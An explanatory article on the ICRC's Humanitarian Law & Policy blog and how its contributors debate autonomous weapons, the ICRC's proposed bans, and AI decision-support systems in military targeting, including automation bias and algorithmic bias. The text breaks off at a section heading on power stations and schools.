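# The ICRC's Humanitarian Law &amp; Policy Blog on AI and autonomous weapons

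## What is the Humanitarian Law &amp; Policy Blog, and does it speak for the ICRC?

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) has published Humanitarian Law & Policy, a blog about the law of war and humanitarian work, since May 2016. Most of its posts are about older problems of war, such as detention, landmines, sieges and attacks on hospitals. Since 2017, a smaller number have dealt with artificial intelligence and with weapons that select their own targets, which states have been discussing at the UN in Geneva for more than a decade.

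The ICRC is a neutral humanitarian organisation, founded in Geneva in 1863. Its staff visit prisoners, trace missing people and bring aid to civilians on all sides of a conflict. It also has a mandate to promote and develop international humanitarian law (IHL), which limits how armed forces and armed groups may fight and protects people who are not, or are no longer, fighting. States make this law, chiefly through treaties such as the Geneva Conventions of 1949. The ICRC interprets the rules, reminds governments of them and sometimes proposes new ones. Governments therefore have reason to care whether a statement about AI comes from the ICRC itself or from an individual writing on its website.

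### The rules and the two technologies

Four rules of IHL come up again and again in the posts on AI.

- Distinction: attackers must tell combatants and military objectives apart from civilians and civilian objects, and may aim only at the military side. Gunners may shell an ammunition depot but not the school across the road.
- Proportionality: attackers must hold back, even from a lawful target, if they expect civilian harm that would be excessive compared with the military advantage. A pilot may not bring down a full apartment block to kill one sentry on the roof.
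- Precautions in attack: people who plan or order an attack must do what is feasible to check the target and reduce harm to civilians. If civilians work in an arms factory by day, the planners may have to strike at night.
- Constant care: forces must try to spare civilians throughout their military operations, and not only when they attack. An officer moving a column of tanks keeps it away from a crowded market if another road will do.

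The ICRC's *Frequently asked questions* on military AI states that IHL applies to every means and method of warfare, including AI. It also distinguishes between two technologies that news reports often treat as one.

An autonomous weapon system (AWS), in the ICRC's usage, is a weapon that, once activated, selects and applies force to targets without further human intervention. The definition does not require AI, since a simple sensor and a trigger can be enough. For example, a crew might launch a drone over a stretch of front line, where its software searches for the heat signature of a tank engine. The crew chooses the area, the time and the target profile, which is the generalised description that the drone matches against its sensor data, but does not choose the particular tank and may never know which one the drone hit. The ICRC stressed this point in its 2021 position on autonomous weapons,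 reprinted in 2022.

An AI decision support system (AI DSS) is software that analyses data and advises people, while a person formally decides. For example, it might sift drone footage and intercepted calls and give an officer a list of suspected command posts, and the officer then decides whether to order a strike. Zhou and Greipl (2024), in *Artificial intelligence in military decision-making*, describe systems whose outputs help people decide whom or what to attack, and where, when and how. They say that in legal judgements, such outputs may inform human judgement but must not replace it. Since a person takes the last step with decision support, the worry is whether that person is really judging or merely approving the output, whereas with an autonomous weapon the worry is what people still control after they activate it.

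### How the blog works

The ICRC (2016) announced the launch on 19 May 2016 and linked the blog to its academic journal, the *International Review of the Red Cross*. The journal's editor-in-chief, Vincent Bernard, and the blog's first editor, Raphaël Dallaire Ferland, wrote in *Introducing Humanitarian Law & Policy* (2016) that they wanted the blog to connect academic research with work in the field. They called it an "experimental space" that would not bind its authors' institutions. Their initial list of themes included new technologies of warfare.

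Elizabeth Rushing is now the blog's editor-in-chief. Its guidelines for contributors call for posts of 1,500 to 1,800 words that put the conclusion first and explain acronyms. The intended readers are specialists: government lawyers, policy-makers, diplomats, scholars, think tanks, aid organisations, the ICRC's own practitioners and "armed actors", a term that can include rebel groups as well as national armies. The home page menu is in English, French, Spanish, Portuguese, Chinese and Arabic, though the Arabic link leads to a separate ICRC blog, *Al-Insani*. Many posts are also released as audio. For instance, the blog posted a recording of Viveros Álvarez (2024), *The risks and inefficacies of AI systems in military targeting support*, on its SoundCloud account the same day as the text.

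The blog's audio feed gives a rough idea of how much of its recent output concerns AI. LanguaTalk's podcast listing, *ICRC Humanitarian Law and Policy Blog*, shows 100 episodes between April 2024 and April 2026, 14 of which have AI or autonomous weapons in the title.

In-house or outside specialists, depending on the subject, review every submission. The editors may then change its language, content and structure before the author checks the result. This process is less thorough than a journal's peer review but much more thorough than the review at most blogs.

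The editors also refuse posts whose primary purpose is to undermine the ICRC or the wider Red Cross and Red Crescent Movement, posts that could endanger ICRC staff or operations, and posts whose primary purpose is to denounce a party to a conflict. The guidelines do not explain the last exclusion, but it is probably there because the ICRC needs the consent of armies and armed groups to reach prisoners and civilians. A commander who reads an accusation on an ICRC website may overlook a disclaimer and assume the ICRC is making the accusation.

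Under this wording, an author may still criticise a belligerent in passing, but in practice the AI posts tend to mention current wars as background. Bruun and Goussac (2026), in *Collaboration without over-reliance*, for example, open with mounting reports of AI in targeting "from Gaza to Venezuela to Iran and Lebanon", name no armed force as the user, and turn at once to what states should expect of their suppliers. The exclusion covers parties to a conflict but not the firms that equip them, and Bruun and Goussac are much blunter about these firms. They list seven, among them Palantir, Anduril and Anthropic, whose websites and recruitment pages hardly refer to IHL.

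So the blog is a good place to learn how lawyers think an AI targeting tool should be judged, but readers have to go to journalists, human rights organisations and UN investigators to find out whether a particular army recently broke the law with one. Only the editors know how many submissions the rule has kept out.

### Two strands of writing on AI

The older strand grew out of a meeting in Geneva on 28 and 29 August 2017, where the ICRC convened a small group of independent experts to discuss whether ethics, and not only law, requires human control over weapons. The ICRC published its own main conclusions in a report, *Ethics and autonomous weapon systems*. The blog covered the subject in a mini-series, which opened on 4 October 2017 with *Autonomous weapon systems & the dictates of public conscience*, a short introduction with a warning not to take the coming posts as ICRC policy. Alex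 Leveringhaus, Rob Sparrow, Neil Davison, Ariadna Pop and Paul Scharre then wrote under their own names.

The mini-series became a regular theme. By December 2018 the blog listed eleven signed posts under autonomous weapons, and the editors had timed several of them to UN meetings. Scharre's appeared in April 2018 as delegates gathered in Geneva, and Elke Schwarz's appeared in August, the same week as another session.

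The second strand, on AI in military decision-making, opened on 29 August 2024 with the post by Zhou and Greipl. Its forerunners include *Algorithms of war* (2023), by ICRC advisers Ruben Stewart and Georgia Hinds, which covered similar ground ten months earlier. Four more posts followed in September 2024. The next seven came more slowly, the last of them on 29 October 2026. That makes twelve posts, going by the series labels in the blog's recent and earlier listings of posts on AI.

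The same labels show a change of subject. None of the posts in those listings from mid-June 2024 to mid-August 2026 has the "Autonomous Weapons" tag. During those two years, the blog's writing on AI in war was mostly about software that advises people. The blog returned to autonomous weapons in August and October 2026, and again on 3 December, shortly after a November conference on the subject in Geneva.

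### Who writes

The blog's *Contributors* directory runs to 18 pages. A typical page has 27 names, which would put the total somewhere under 500. The contributors range from Peter Maurer, a former president of the ICRC, to Noel Sharkey, a roboticist who has campaigned for years against autonomous weapons.

The AI strands have far fewer contributors. Fifteen people wrote the twelve posts on military decision-making. ICRC staff wrote or co-wrote at least two of them. Wen Zhou, a legal adviser, co-wrote the opening post, and Cordula Droege, the chief legal officer, wrote the post of 15 October 2026. The ICRC's contributor on autonomous weapons was Davison, who wrote *Autonomous weapon systems* (2018) for the first mini-series.

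Academics make up a second group. Zhou's co-author, Anna Rosalie Greipl, is a researcher at the Geneva Academy of International Humanitarian Law and Human Rights. Harper, the Academy's head of research and policy, wrote the post *Will AI fundamentally alter how wars are initiated, fought and concluded?* (2024). Schwarz, a professor of political theory at Queen Mary University London, wrote for the blog again in *The (im)possibility of responsible military AI governance* (2024).

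Among the think tanks, the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) stands out. Laura Bruun, Marta Bo and Netta Goussac all work there, studying arms and conflict. Besides the post on industry, SIPRI researchers wrote *‘Constant care’ must be taken to address bias in military AI* (Bruun and Bo, 2025). Bruun had also written for the blog on autonomous weapons in 2021 and 2024, which makes her one of its most regular contributors on either AI or autonomous weapons.

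Practitioners are harder to find in the AI posts, though the blog does publish them on other weapons. Kuwali (2026), for example, writes as a brigadier general and chair of Malawi's national committee on IHL in *Why Africa should act now on explosive weapons in populated areas*. The institutions that recur in the AI posts are in Stockholm, Geneva and London. An exception is *The machines must not choose who dies* (2026), by the Jesuit Eberechukwu Owuamanam, which draws on work in the Global South and warns that automated weapons will do the most harm to people who can neither make them nor defend themselves against them. Institutional addresses are a crude measure of regional diversity, because a researcher in Europe may come from anywhere. Still, the founding editors promised "a diversity of voices across regions", and the blog has not yet fully achieved this on AI. People who have lived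 under drones or worked in a targeting cell could also tell its readers things that legal scholars cannot.

### Whose view is it?

Formally, the blog does not speak for the ICRC. According to a disclaimer on its About page, the ICRC hosts the blog, but the posts do not position the organisation "in any way" and are not its policy or doctrine unless specifically marked as such. The contributors' guidelines repeat this.

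The disclaimer is easy to believe for posts by outside authors. The ICRC has long asked states to keep human control over the use of force, yet in 2018 the blog published Schwarz's *The (im)possibility of meaningful human control for lethal autonomous weapon systems*. It later published another post in which she argues that features of AI itself make it harder to govern. The blog would not have published her again if the ICRC wanted only support for its own position.

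Whether Droege speaks for the ICRC on the blog is harder to determine. In *We cannot let AI be deployed on the battlefield without oversight*, a statement to the UN Security Council, she spoke as the ICRC's chief legal officer and in its name. The summary line of her October 2026 post, *AI will not set its own limits in warfare. States must*, calls on states to establish rules on autonomous weapons, which is also the ICRC's official position. Under a literal reading of the disclaimer, the post does not speak for the ICRC unless marked otherwise, but most diplomats will rightly read it as more than her private opinion.

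The ICRC does not keep the blog entirely separate from its official positions. On its official page about autonomous weapons, a paragraph with its formal recommendations to states sits directly above a link to the blog's posts on the subject. The post of 3 December, *Machines should not make life and death decisions* (2026), calls for a specific ban on anti-personnel AWS, meaning autonomous weapons designed or used to target human beings directly. The ICRC calls for that ban too, but a post is not ICRC policy just because it agrees with it. Better sources for a government that wants to quote the ICRC are the 2021 position, the legal analysis in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and IHL* (2025), and the position paper in which the ICRC (2026) sets out what a new international instrument must prohibit.

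## Which autonomous weapons does the ICRC want banned, and how do the blog's authors argue about it?

The ICRC wants states to ban autonomous weapons that target human beings and those whose effects people cannot sufficiently predict. It would allow the rest under strict limits, and writes in an advocacy paper that "the aim is not to ban all autonomous weapons" (ICRC, 2026). The ICRC (2021) set out this position on 12 May 2021. It had been asking for international limits since 2015, but had left open whether states should write them into a treaty or only into policy standards and shared practice. In 2021 it favoured binding law.

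### How the weapon comes to strike

A person activates or launches the autonomous weapon. Its sensors then measure things such as heat, shape, movement, weight or radar reflections, and it fires if the readings match the target profile. The user does not know the exact target, time or place in advance.

The ICRC considers a weapon autonomous if no person chose its specific target. A missile that steers itself towards a ship an officer has picked is therefore not autonomous in this sense. A landmine is a crude autonomous weapon, because whoever steps on it sets it off.

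Armed forces have good reasons to want autonomous weapons. An autonomous weapon can react faster than a person and keep attacking when the enemy jams its radio link. One crew can also launch many more of them than it could steer.

The legal difficulty is that the user of an autonomous weapon has to judge every strike it might make before activating it, whereas a soldier with a rifle can judge the person in front of him. The ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2025) treats each attack as beginning at activation, because that is the last moment when a person is sure to be able to apply the law.

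### The two bans

The ban on unpredictable AWS would cover weapons whose effects people cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain. One example would be a drone whose software keeps learning in flight, so that by the afternoon it strikes things it would have ignored in the morning. The humanitarian worry is that such a weapon will unintentionally kill civilians or escalate a conflict.

The legal reason for this ban is that IHL already forbids weapons that users cannot direct at a specific military objective, or whose effects they cannot limit. A commander who does not know what will trigger a strike can do neither. It is also hard to hold anybody responsible when no one can explain why the weapon hit a particular person. The ban would mostly spell out which AWS are already unlawful. The ICRC gives no separate ethical reason for it, but its general ethical concern about all AWS that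 endanger people is that sensors and software replace human decisions about life and death.

The ban on anti-personnel AWS would add more to existing law. The legal argument for it is that a person's protection depends on what they are doing and why, and can change within seconds. The ICRC gives the example of a civilian who steals weapons from a military base. If he is stealing them for the enemy, soldiers may attack him as a fighter for as long as he is taking part in hostilities, but they may not if he wants the weapons for himself.

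Surrender is just as hard to put into a target profile. A soldier laying down his rifle may look to a sensor much like one about to raise it. States also disagree about the white flag, which Belgium and France take as surrender and Canada and the United States take as a wish to negotiate. The ICRC does not say that every use of an AWS against people is already illegal, but it finds it "difficult to envisage realistic combat situations" in which an AWS could target people without a significant risk of violations.

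The humanitarian reason is the risk to civilians and to soldiers who are wounded, sick or surrendering, especially in cities. The ethical reason concerns agency, responsibility and dignity. A machine cannot bear moral responsibility, and the ICRC argues that if nobody deliberates about a killing, nobody has recognised the victim's dignity. The ICRC also points out that a soldier may hold fire even when the law permits shooting.

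### The limits on all other autonomous weapons

For AWS outside the two bans, the ICRC wants a combination of limits:

- Type of target: only military objectives by nature, such as tanks, warships, military radars and incoming missiles. A hotel can become a lawful target while soldiers sleep there, but it stops being one when they leave.
- Duration, area and scale: a short enough time, a small enough area and few enough strikes for the user to foresee what the weapon might meet.
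- Situation: only places without civilians or civilian objects, such as the high seas far from shipping lanes.
- Supervision: a person who can follow what the weapon is doing, intervene and switch it off in time.

The humanitarian purpose of these limits is to keep civilians out of the weapon's reach. The legal purpose is to ensure that the user's judgement at activation still holds when the weapon strikes. Ethically, the ICRC is also concerned about people who die as a result of a machine's calculation without being its target. Armed forces already used most AWS within roughly these limits in 2021.

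### Three examples

A warship's missile defence would be allowed under the ICRC's proposed rules. It fires at incoming missiles, which are military by nature, and usually nobody else is nearby on the open sea. Supervision is the requirement it meets least well. Systems such as Phalanx and SeaRAM complete their response within seconds, as Schwarz noted in her August 2018 post, so an operator has almost no chance to step in. The crew controls the system mainly by deciding when and where to switch it on.

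A loitering munition is a drone with a warhead that circles until it finds a target. If a unit sends one to look for vehicles near a town, whether the ICRC's proposed rules would allow it depends on its target profile and where it can fly. A profile for utility trucks would break the limit on targets, because fleeing families drive them too. A profile for tanks would meet that limit, but the munition could still kill people in the street beside a tank, so the unit would have to confine it to areas without civilians. If the unit sets the munition to strike troop carriers and can reasonably expect civilian vehicles to trigger it, the ICRC considers that an indiscriminate attack, which is already illegal.

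The ICRC's proposed ban would cover a drone that searches for armed people, however good its camera, because an armed person is not always a lawful target. A farmer may carry a rifle to guard against thieves, and a wounded fighter may still have one across his chest. The ban would apply even if the drone were sent only where there are no civilians, because it also protects soldiers who are surrendering or unconscious.

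The distinction between people and objects is not clean, since the ICRC's scheme would let an AWS destroy a tank with three people inside. A report that the ICRC published with SIPRI in 2020 acknowledged that the ethical concerns about targeting people could extend to inhabited vehicles, aircraft and buildings. The distinction is easier to defend on legal grounds, because a person can surrender while a tank remains a military objective from one minute to the next.

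### What the ICRC changed in 2025 and 2026

The position paper of October 2025 kept both bans and made some of the limits firmer. In 2021 the ICRC had given limiting targets to military objectives by nature, and use to places without civilians, as examples of possible restrictions. In 2025 it asked for exactly those restrictions. It became more flexible on supervision, asking that users be able to supervise and intervene "to the maximum extent feasible" and that the weapon destroy or neutralise itself where they cannot. The Hague Convention of 1907 on submarine contact mines already required certain mines to become harmless once their users lost control of them.

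The ICRC also made two legal arguments. If another available weapon would let people intervene and spare civilians, the duty of precaution may require them to use it instead of an AWS. Swarms of anti-personnel AWS that cannot recognise surrender or injury might break the rule against fighting so as to leave no survivors.

The paper is less clear about machine learning, which it names as a likely source of unpredictable effects. The concern makes sense for software that changes during an attack, but many image-recognition programs stay fixed after training, and an army could test one for months before using it. The ICRC asks that users be able to predict effects "with a reasonable degree of certainty", but does not say how much testing would meet that standard. Depending on how much is required, the ban could cover a few exotic weapons or a large share of modern ones.

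The next paper, the ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), responded to a draft by the group of states that discusses AWS under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a UN treaty. The ICRC called the draft a strong enough basis for negotiations. The draft prohibited using AWS whose effects people cannot anticipate and limit as IHL requires, which is close to the ICRC's proposed ban on unpredictable weapons. It did not prohibit anti-personnel AWS, and it no longer restricted targets to military objectives by nature, as an earlier version had.

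The ICRC proposed a paragraph to fill each gap. One would ban AWS "triggered by the presence, proximity or contact of one or more persons", wording that follows the treaty ban on anti-personnel mines. It would also ban AWS whose target profile represents people in any other way. The other paragraph would restore the limit on targets. The ICRC gave two further reasons for protecting people. Police forces might adopt anti-personnel AWS, although human rights law allows police to use force only as a last resort. Armed groups, criminals and terrorists might acquire the weapons.

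### Is there something special about being killed by a machine?

The blog's authors, who write for themselves and not for the ICRC, have had their sharpest ethical disagreement over the proposed ban on targeting people. Ariadna Pop (2018), a Swiss diplomat with a doctorate in philosophy, argues in *Autonomous weapon systems: A threat to human dignity?* that campaigners should stop appealing to dignity until they can say what they mean by it.

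Pop examines two meanings of dignity. On the first, which comes from Kant, people have an inner worth because they can govern their own actions. Killing people against their will attacks that capacity, but it does so just as much with a rifle or a remote-controlled missile as with an AWS. On the second, dignity is a high rank that all human beings share, and being killed by something of lower rank insults it. Pop replies that death by a bacterium would then be an insult too, and adds that opponents of AWS usually have the Kantian meaning in mind. She concludes only that dignity gives no reason to object to AWS more than to other weapons, not that AWS are morally harmless.

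Pop is right that campaigners often use the word "dignity" to end an argument. But she judges dignity mainly by the harm a weapon does, and many of the people she criticises object to how the decision to kill is made. They might say that before you kill someone, you owe it to them to at least consider whether they should die. Owuamanam makes a similar argument in his August 2026 post, which draws on an encyclical by Pope Leo XIV. He writes that the person who authorises the weapon's deployment is "never made to look the killing in the eye", and that nobody weighs the particular death in their conscience and chooses it.

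This partly answers Pop, but the same reasoning would also apply to artillery crews, who for more than a century have killed people they never saw. Owuamanam would have to explain why choosing coordinates is a decision of conscience and choosing a target profile is not. One possible answer, based on the ICRC's definition, is that the gunner has at least chosen a specific building and time.

Owuamanam's comparison with blinding lasers, which states banned in 1995 before their use had spread, fits autonomous weapons better than his comparison with poison. He says states banned poison because its users cannot predict or contain whom it kills. That is a reason to ban unpredictable autonomous weapons, but not a drone that reliably struck only enemy soldiers.

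Campaigners often argue that AWS cannot tell civilians from combatants. Rosert and Sauer, in *Prohibiting Autonomous Weapons*, warn that on this argument the weapons become acceptable as soon as they can tell the difference. For this tactical reason, they recommend putting dignity first. The ICRC uses both kinds of argument, though it deliberately left ethics out of its 2025 legal analysis.

The post of 3 December 2026 links its call for a ban to the moral claim that machines should not decide who lives or dies. It appeared 13 days after the ICRC (2026) expressed regret that a CCW conference had failed to agree on a mandate to negotiate a treaty.

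### Has it already happened?

Owuamanam believes that an AWS has already attacked people. He cites a report that a loitering munition attacked retreating fighters in Libya in 2020 without a person authorising the specific strike, and notes that many people call it the first such use against human beings. But experts quoted by the news agency AFP in August 2026 saw no confirmed case.

The ICRC's view is closer to that of the experts. In 2021 it knew of no anti-personnel AWS in use apart from landmines, and in 2025 it still wrote that armed forces use AWS against objects rather than people. Its 2025 paper cites the UN panel of experts on Libya only in a footnote to a passage on wider trends.

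Such cases are hard to prove because some loitering munitions can work with or without an operator choosing the target, and the wreckage may not show which mode the crew used. The Libya case is best treated as reported but unconfirmed. The ICRC presents the ban as a way to write current restraint into law, and each confirmed use would make that harder to argue.

### Can people really stay in control?

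Many states and campaigners have asked for "meaningful human control" over weapons without agreeing on what it means. Two posts from August 2018 show why the term is hard to define.

Merel Ekelhof's *Autonomous weapons* (2018) draws on interviews and conversations with more than 50 practitioners. Ekelhof describes an F-16 pilot who bombs a military compound on a cloudy night in heavy rain. Before take-off, the pilot receives the coordinates, an estimate of civilian harm and a recommendation of which bombs to use. He flies to the area from which a bomb can reach the compound, the computer suggests when to release it, and he presses a switch. The bomb then steers itself by GPS. The pilot probably never sees the compound, and he does not gather intelligence or carry out a legal analysis at any point.

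This ordinary mission may well lack human control if control means that the person who releases the weapon understands and judges the strike. But intelligence staff, lawyers and commanders have already examined the target, so Ekelhof concludes that control is spread across the whole organisation and that people are looking for it in the wrong place. She warns that new rules based on a misunderstanding of this practice could weaken existing law.

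Schwarz doubts that people can keep control in any morally serious sense, and gives three reasons.

- Habits of mind: people tend to trust a computer's answer and stop looking for evidence against it, even when their job is to check it.
- Data: software can use only what someone has turned into data, and enmity or friendship is much harder to label than a chair. People may also be unable to follow its reasoning. In the "flash crash" of 2010, trading programs helped knock 600 points off the Dow Jones index within minutes, and investigators needed years to work out why.
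- Time: speed is a large part of the appeal of these weapons, and it leaves nobody time to think.

Ekelhof is persuasive about how armed forces work, but her example is an easier case than an AWS. Her planners examined one compound, whereas the planners of an AWS attack examine a target profile and an area, and must hope that nothing unexpected matches the profile. The organisation can keep control only if the profile, the area and the time are narrow enough. Schwarz's points about speed and misplaced trust are strongest against a plan that relies on an operator to catch mistakes. They are weaker against limits that people set beforehand, though her point about data applies there too.

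This favours the ICRC's approach of asking for specific limits. In a submission to the UN Secretary-General in March 2024, the ICRC said that human control should guide a treaty even if its text does not list it as a requirement.

### Does the law require a human decision?

Eric Talbot Jensen's *The human nature of international humanitarian law* (2018) supposes that a machine could protect victims of war better than humans do, and asks whether IHL promises those victims the "best protections possible" or only the "best protections humanly possible".

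Jensen imagines an AWS linked to sensors all over an area, which might pick out a fighter in a crowd more reliably than a soldier could and would not get angry, frightened or tired. If the law requires the best possible result, states should encourage such weapons, and some people would say that states must build them. If the law requires human judgement, engineers should build tools that help people decide. Jensen doesn't settle which of these the law requires, but he insists on thorough testing in either case. He also notes that sceptics often avoid the question by doubting that the technology will work, which leaves open whether it would be lawful if it did.

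The ICRC argues that human beings must apply the law. The law's rules on precautions are addressed to "those who plan or decide upon an attack", and a machine cannot be held responsible for a violation. Machines may carry out technical tasks, but people must decide whether an attack is lawful and whether the machine's work is good enough to base that decision on. Some autonomous weapons would still be allowed, because the user can make this judgement when activating the weapon, provided that its possible strikes are few and foreseeable.

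The ICRC rejects the comparison behind the claim that AWS would comply with the law better than soldiers, because a person uses the weapon in both cases. It instead compares people who attack targets they have chosen with people who use AWS against targets they have not specifically chosen. It argues that the second group finds it harder to foresee and limit the effects of their attacks. An army with better sensors can also give them to its soldiers and let the soldiers choose the targets.

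This is a good reply for most attacks, because it removes the assumption that accuracy requires autonomy. It works less well for missile defence, where a person may be too slow to make any choice. It also relies on how the weapons work and includes no data comparing the civilian harm from each kind of attack. If tests in realistic conditions showed that a particular AWS harmed fewer civilians than soldiers with the same sensors did, the ICRC's humanitarian case against that weapon would be much weaker. Its case against letting the weapon target people would then rest mainly on ethics, including the idea of dignity that Pop wanted to set aside.

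## What does the blog say about AI that helps people choose targets?

Most of the blog's contributors accept that software may help armed forces choose targets, so long as a person judges whether each attack is lawful. They are much less sure that people can make this judgment well when the software is fast, hard to understand and usually right. One argues that armed forces should not rely on such software for targeting at all.

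### From data to attack

Suppose that an army is looking for an enemy command post in a town, and that it uses an AI decision support system (AI DSS), which advises while a person formally decides. The work might go like this:

1. Collection: drones film the streets, and the army gathers phone signals, satellite images and social media posts. Under the duty of constant care, somebody should make sure that the army also learns where civilians live and move.
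2. Analysis: the software looks for patterns that resemble earlier command posts, such as many radios in one building. People have chosen the examples it learned from and the score at which it raises an alert.
3. Output: the system marks a house as a likely command post, suggests a bomb and estimates that four civilians will die.
4. Review: an officer now has three legal judgements to make. Under distinction, is the house really a military objective? Under proportionality, would four civilian deaths be excessive for this command post? Under precautions, has the staff done what it feasibly can to check the target, and would a smaller bomb, a later hour or a warning spare people?
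5. Attack: the duty of precaution lasts until the bomb falls. If a wedding party arrives next door and the harm would now be excessive, whoever can still stop the strike must do so.

Software can supply facts for each of these judgements, but Zhou and Greipl doubt that it can make them, because it works best on goals that engineers can express mathematically, such as where to position troops. There is no formula for weighing civilian deaths against the military value of destroying a command post.

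### When the reviewer becomes a rubber stamp

In the post that opened the series in August 2024, Zhou and Greipl describe what attracts commanders to these systems. The software can recommend a strategy, plan the transport of weapons, help identify people and objects, match a weapon to a target and estimate civilian harm. It can do all this faster than a human staff, which armed forces hope will let them decide before the enemy does.

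The same speed leaves the reviewer less time to check. Machine-learning systems are also opaque, so the reviewer often cannot find out why the house scored highly. People also tend to trust a machine's output too much, and this automation bias is strongest under pressure. Several systems may also feed into one another, so that an early mistake spreads through the whole plan. Zhou and Greipl fear that somebody will end up approving attacks as a "human rubber stamp".

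Klaus (2024), in *Transcending weapon systems*, writes that automation bias can lead to two kinds of mistake. Operators may miss something because the system missed it, or they may follow a bad suggestion without considering alternatives. Klaus also expects staff to lose the skill of assessing intelligence reports by hand. Colleagues used to quick results may pressure an officer who wants to stop and check. If Klaus is right, the human check will weaken the longer an army uses the system.

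The best evidence for automation bias in the series and its forerunners comes from ICRC advisers Stewart and Hinds, who wrote about it in 2023. In the 2003 Iraq war, American Patriot air defences twice fired at friendly aircraft that the system had mistaken for missiles. Investigators found that "operators were trained to trust the system's software". In a medical study, false AI outputs made even experienced radiologists less accurate. In both cases, trained professionals followed a machine's mistakes, but neither case involved a modern targeting tool, and they do not show how often this happens in a targeting cell.

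Zhou and Greipl propose several safeguards:

- Users should be able to question an output and compare it with data from another source, and should have enough time to do so.
- States should review the legality of AI DSS that form part of a weapon or of the way forces use it, and should consider doing the same for every AI DSS involved in decisions to use force.
- Armed forces should limit some systems to clearly defined tasks or settings, and be especially careful with software that recommends a course of action or predicts how dangerous a person is.
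- They may need to restrict systems that keep learning during use, and must keep AI DSS out of the command and control of nuclear weapons.

Most of these safeguards cost time, and time is what armies buy the software to save.

### Slow down, or stop?

Stewart and Hinds make the fullest case for going slowly. They argue that extra time lets commanders see and understand more and develop more options, including giving a warning or not attacking. Their main example is the American drone strike in Kabul on 29 August 2021, which killed ten civilians. The responsible general said afterwards that his forces had lacked the time to establish a "pattern of life", meaning who comes and goes around a target and when. A computer cannot speed this up, because it requires watching civilians as they go about their day. Old footage of Kabul would not have helped either, because the Taliban takeover had changed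 how people moved.

Supporters of AI DSS reply that software can speed up the dull early steps, leaving more time for the final decision. Stewart and Hinds think this oversimplifies targeting, because planners come to understand a situation by working through it. Their argument is convincing for the plan itself, but less so for a task such as searching hundreds of hours of old video for one lorry, where an analyst learns little and a quick result could free a day for watching the house. The Kabul strike supports their point about time, but it does not show that AI makes commanders hurry.

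Viveros Álvarez, a lawyer who sat on the UN Secretary-General's advisory body on AI, goes further than either pair of authors. She opposes relying on AI decision support systems to identify, select and engage targets, because she regards their faults as permanent. If fighters once misuse a school bus, a system might treat all school buses as targets. It might also flag a man because he went to school with an enemy commander. She worries most that "mass production targeting" could affect more lives than autonomous weapons do, and that even a low error rate could put thousands of civilians at risk.

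Her conclusion is softer than her argument. She ends by asking for effective human judgement before and throughout every operation, which Zhou and Greipl also want. Imperfection is also a weak reason to reject a tool outright, because human analysts make mistakes too. Her point about scale is more important because it concerns whether the tool adds errors that nobody catches. If a staff that used to examine five targets a day now receives a hundred, each target gets a twentieth of the attention.

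### Why a high accuracy score does not settle the matter

A system can be accurate and still flag mostly civilians. In an invented example, a town has 100 fighters and 9,900 civilians, and a system flags 90% of the fighters and wrongly flags 5% of the civilians.

| | In the town | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Fighters | 100 | 90 |
| Civilians | 9,900 | 495 |
| Total | 10,000 | 585 |

Only 90 of the 585 flagged people, about 15%, are fighters. Yet the system has classified 9,495 of the 10,000 people correctly, so its maker could truthfully advertise 95% accuracy, even though a useless system that flagged nobody would be 99% accurate.

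The system's flags are unreliable in this town because fighters are rare there. If the army pointed the same system at 10,000 people of whom 9,000 were fighters, it would flag 8,100 fighters and 50 civilians, and more than 99% of the flags would be correct. Testing the system on a trench line, where most people are fighters, therefore does little to show how often its flags would be correct in a city.

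Human review helps, but it has to be very good. If reviewers cleared four out of five of the wrongly flagged civilians and kept all the fighters, the list would still hold 90 fighters and 99 civilians. Distinction applies to each person attacked, not to the list on average, and the law requires attackers to treat a person as a civilian in case of doubt. Even a correct flag does not establish that a fighter may be attacked, because the fighter may be wounded or surrendering.

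The software's list is still a decent guide to where to look next, because 15% of the people on it are fighters, compared with 1% of the town, but it is a terrible list of people to attack. The same arithmetic applies to human analysts, who would produce the same list if they made the same errors.

The problem will grow if armies increasingly use AI for the "discovery" of targets, as Schwarz expects. In discovery, software searches large populations, made up almost entirely of civilians, for suspicious people instead of helping to recognise enemies the army already knows about.

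### Whose errors, and against whom?

The invented error rate of 5% applies equally to all civilians, but a real system may make more errors with some groups than others. Suppose 1,000 of the civilians are migrant workers. The system could wrongly flag 30% of them and only about 2% of the others, and the overall rate would still be 5%. Algorithmic bias means errors that fall systematically and unfairly on particular groups.

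Ingvild Bode, a political scientist at the University of Southern Denmark, describes three sources of bias in *Falling under the radar* (2024), a post published some months before the series began. The training data may show some groups too often or too rarely. Developers bring in their own assumptions when they label the data and choose what the system should look for. People then act on biased outputs and so produce new data that seem to confirm those outputs.

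The last of these is especially dangerous in war. In *The problem of algorithmic bias in AI-based military decision support systems* (2024), Bode and the doctoral researcher Ishmael Bhila give the example of a system that keeps marking people of a certain appearance from one neighbourhood as threats. They warn that the system may come to treat everyone who fits the description as a threat unless somebody notices in time. They also cite research suggesting that people can pick up a system's bias and keep it after they stop using the system.

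For figures, Bode cites a 2018 study of civilian technology, in which Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru examined three face-recognition programs. The worst failed on a third of dark-skinned women. The study shows that a program with a respectable overall score can still do very badly on a particular group, though its figures can't be used as error rates for a military system in 2026.

Bode thinks technical fixes won't be enough because bias starts in society. She wants technology firms to change their professional culture and hire a wider range of people. This would probably help less in war than she hopes, because a diverse team in California may still not know who in a distant town buys prepaid phone cards.

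That example comes from Bruun and Bo, whose August 2025 post is the most useful on how bias leads to harm. They describe two kinds of error. In the first, the system misidentifies a civilian as a threat. Its designers may have treated prepaid phone cards as a sign of enemy status, although migrant workers also use them, or groups of armed men as fighters, although the men may be hunting. In the second, the system fails to detect a civilian. If its training data include few wheelchair users, it may omit them from its count of people near a target, and the officer who weighs proportionality will start from a number that is too low.

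The second route gets less attention, and human reviewers are less likely to catch it. They can recheck a man the system has flagged, but nothing prompts them to look for someone missing from the estimate.

Bruun and Bo argue that reducing bias may be a legal duty, not only good practice, because constant care has to extend to the whole civilian population. They are more cautious about the ban on "adverse distinction", the IHL rule against discrimination on grounds such as race, sex and religion. The ban clearly protects people in the power of a party to the conflict, but lawyers disagree on whether it also governs targeting. Their main remedies are human judgement, with several layers of checking, and data that represent the local population. They admit that collecting such data has a drawback, because an army has to watch everybody in a town to be able to recognise them all.

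### Power stations and schools

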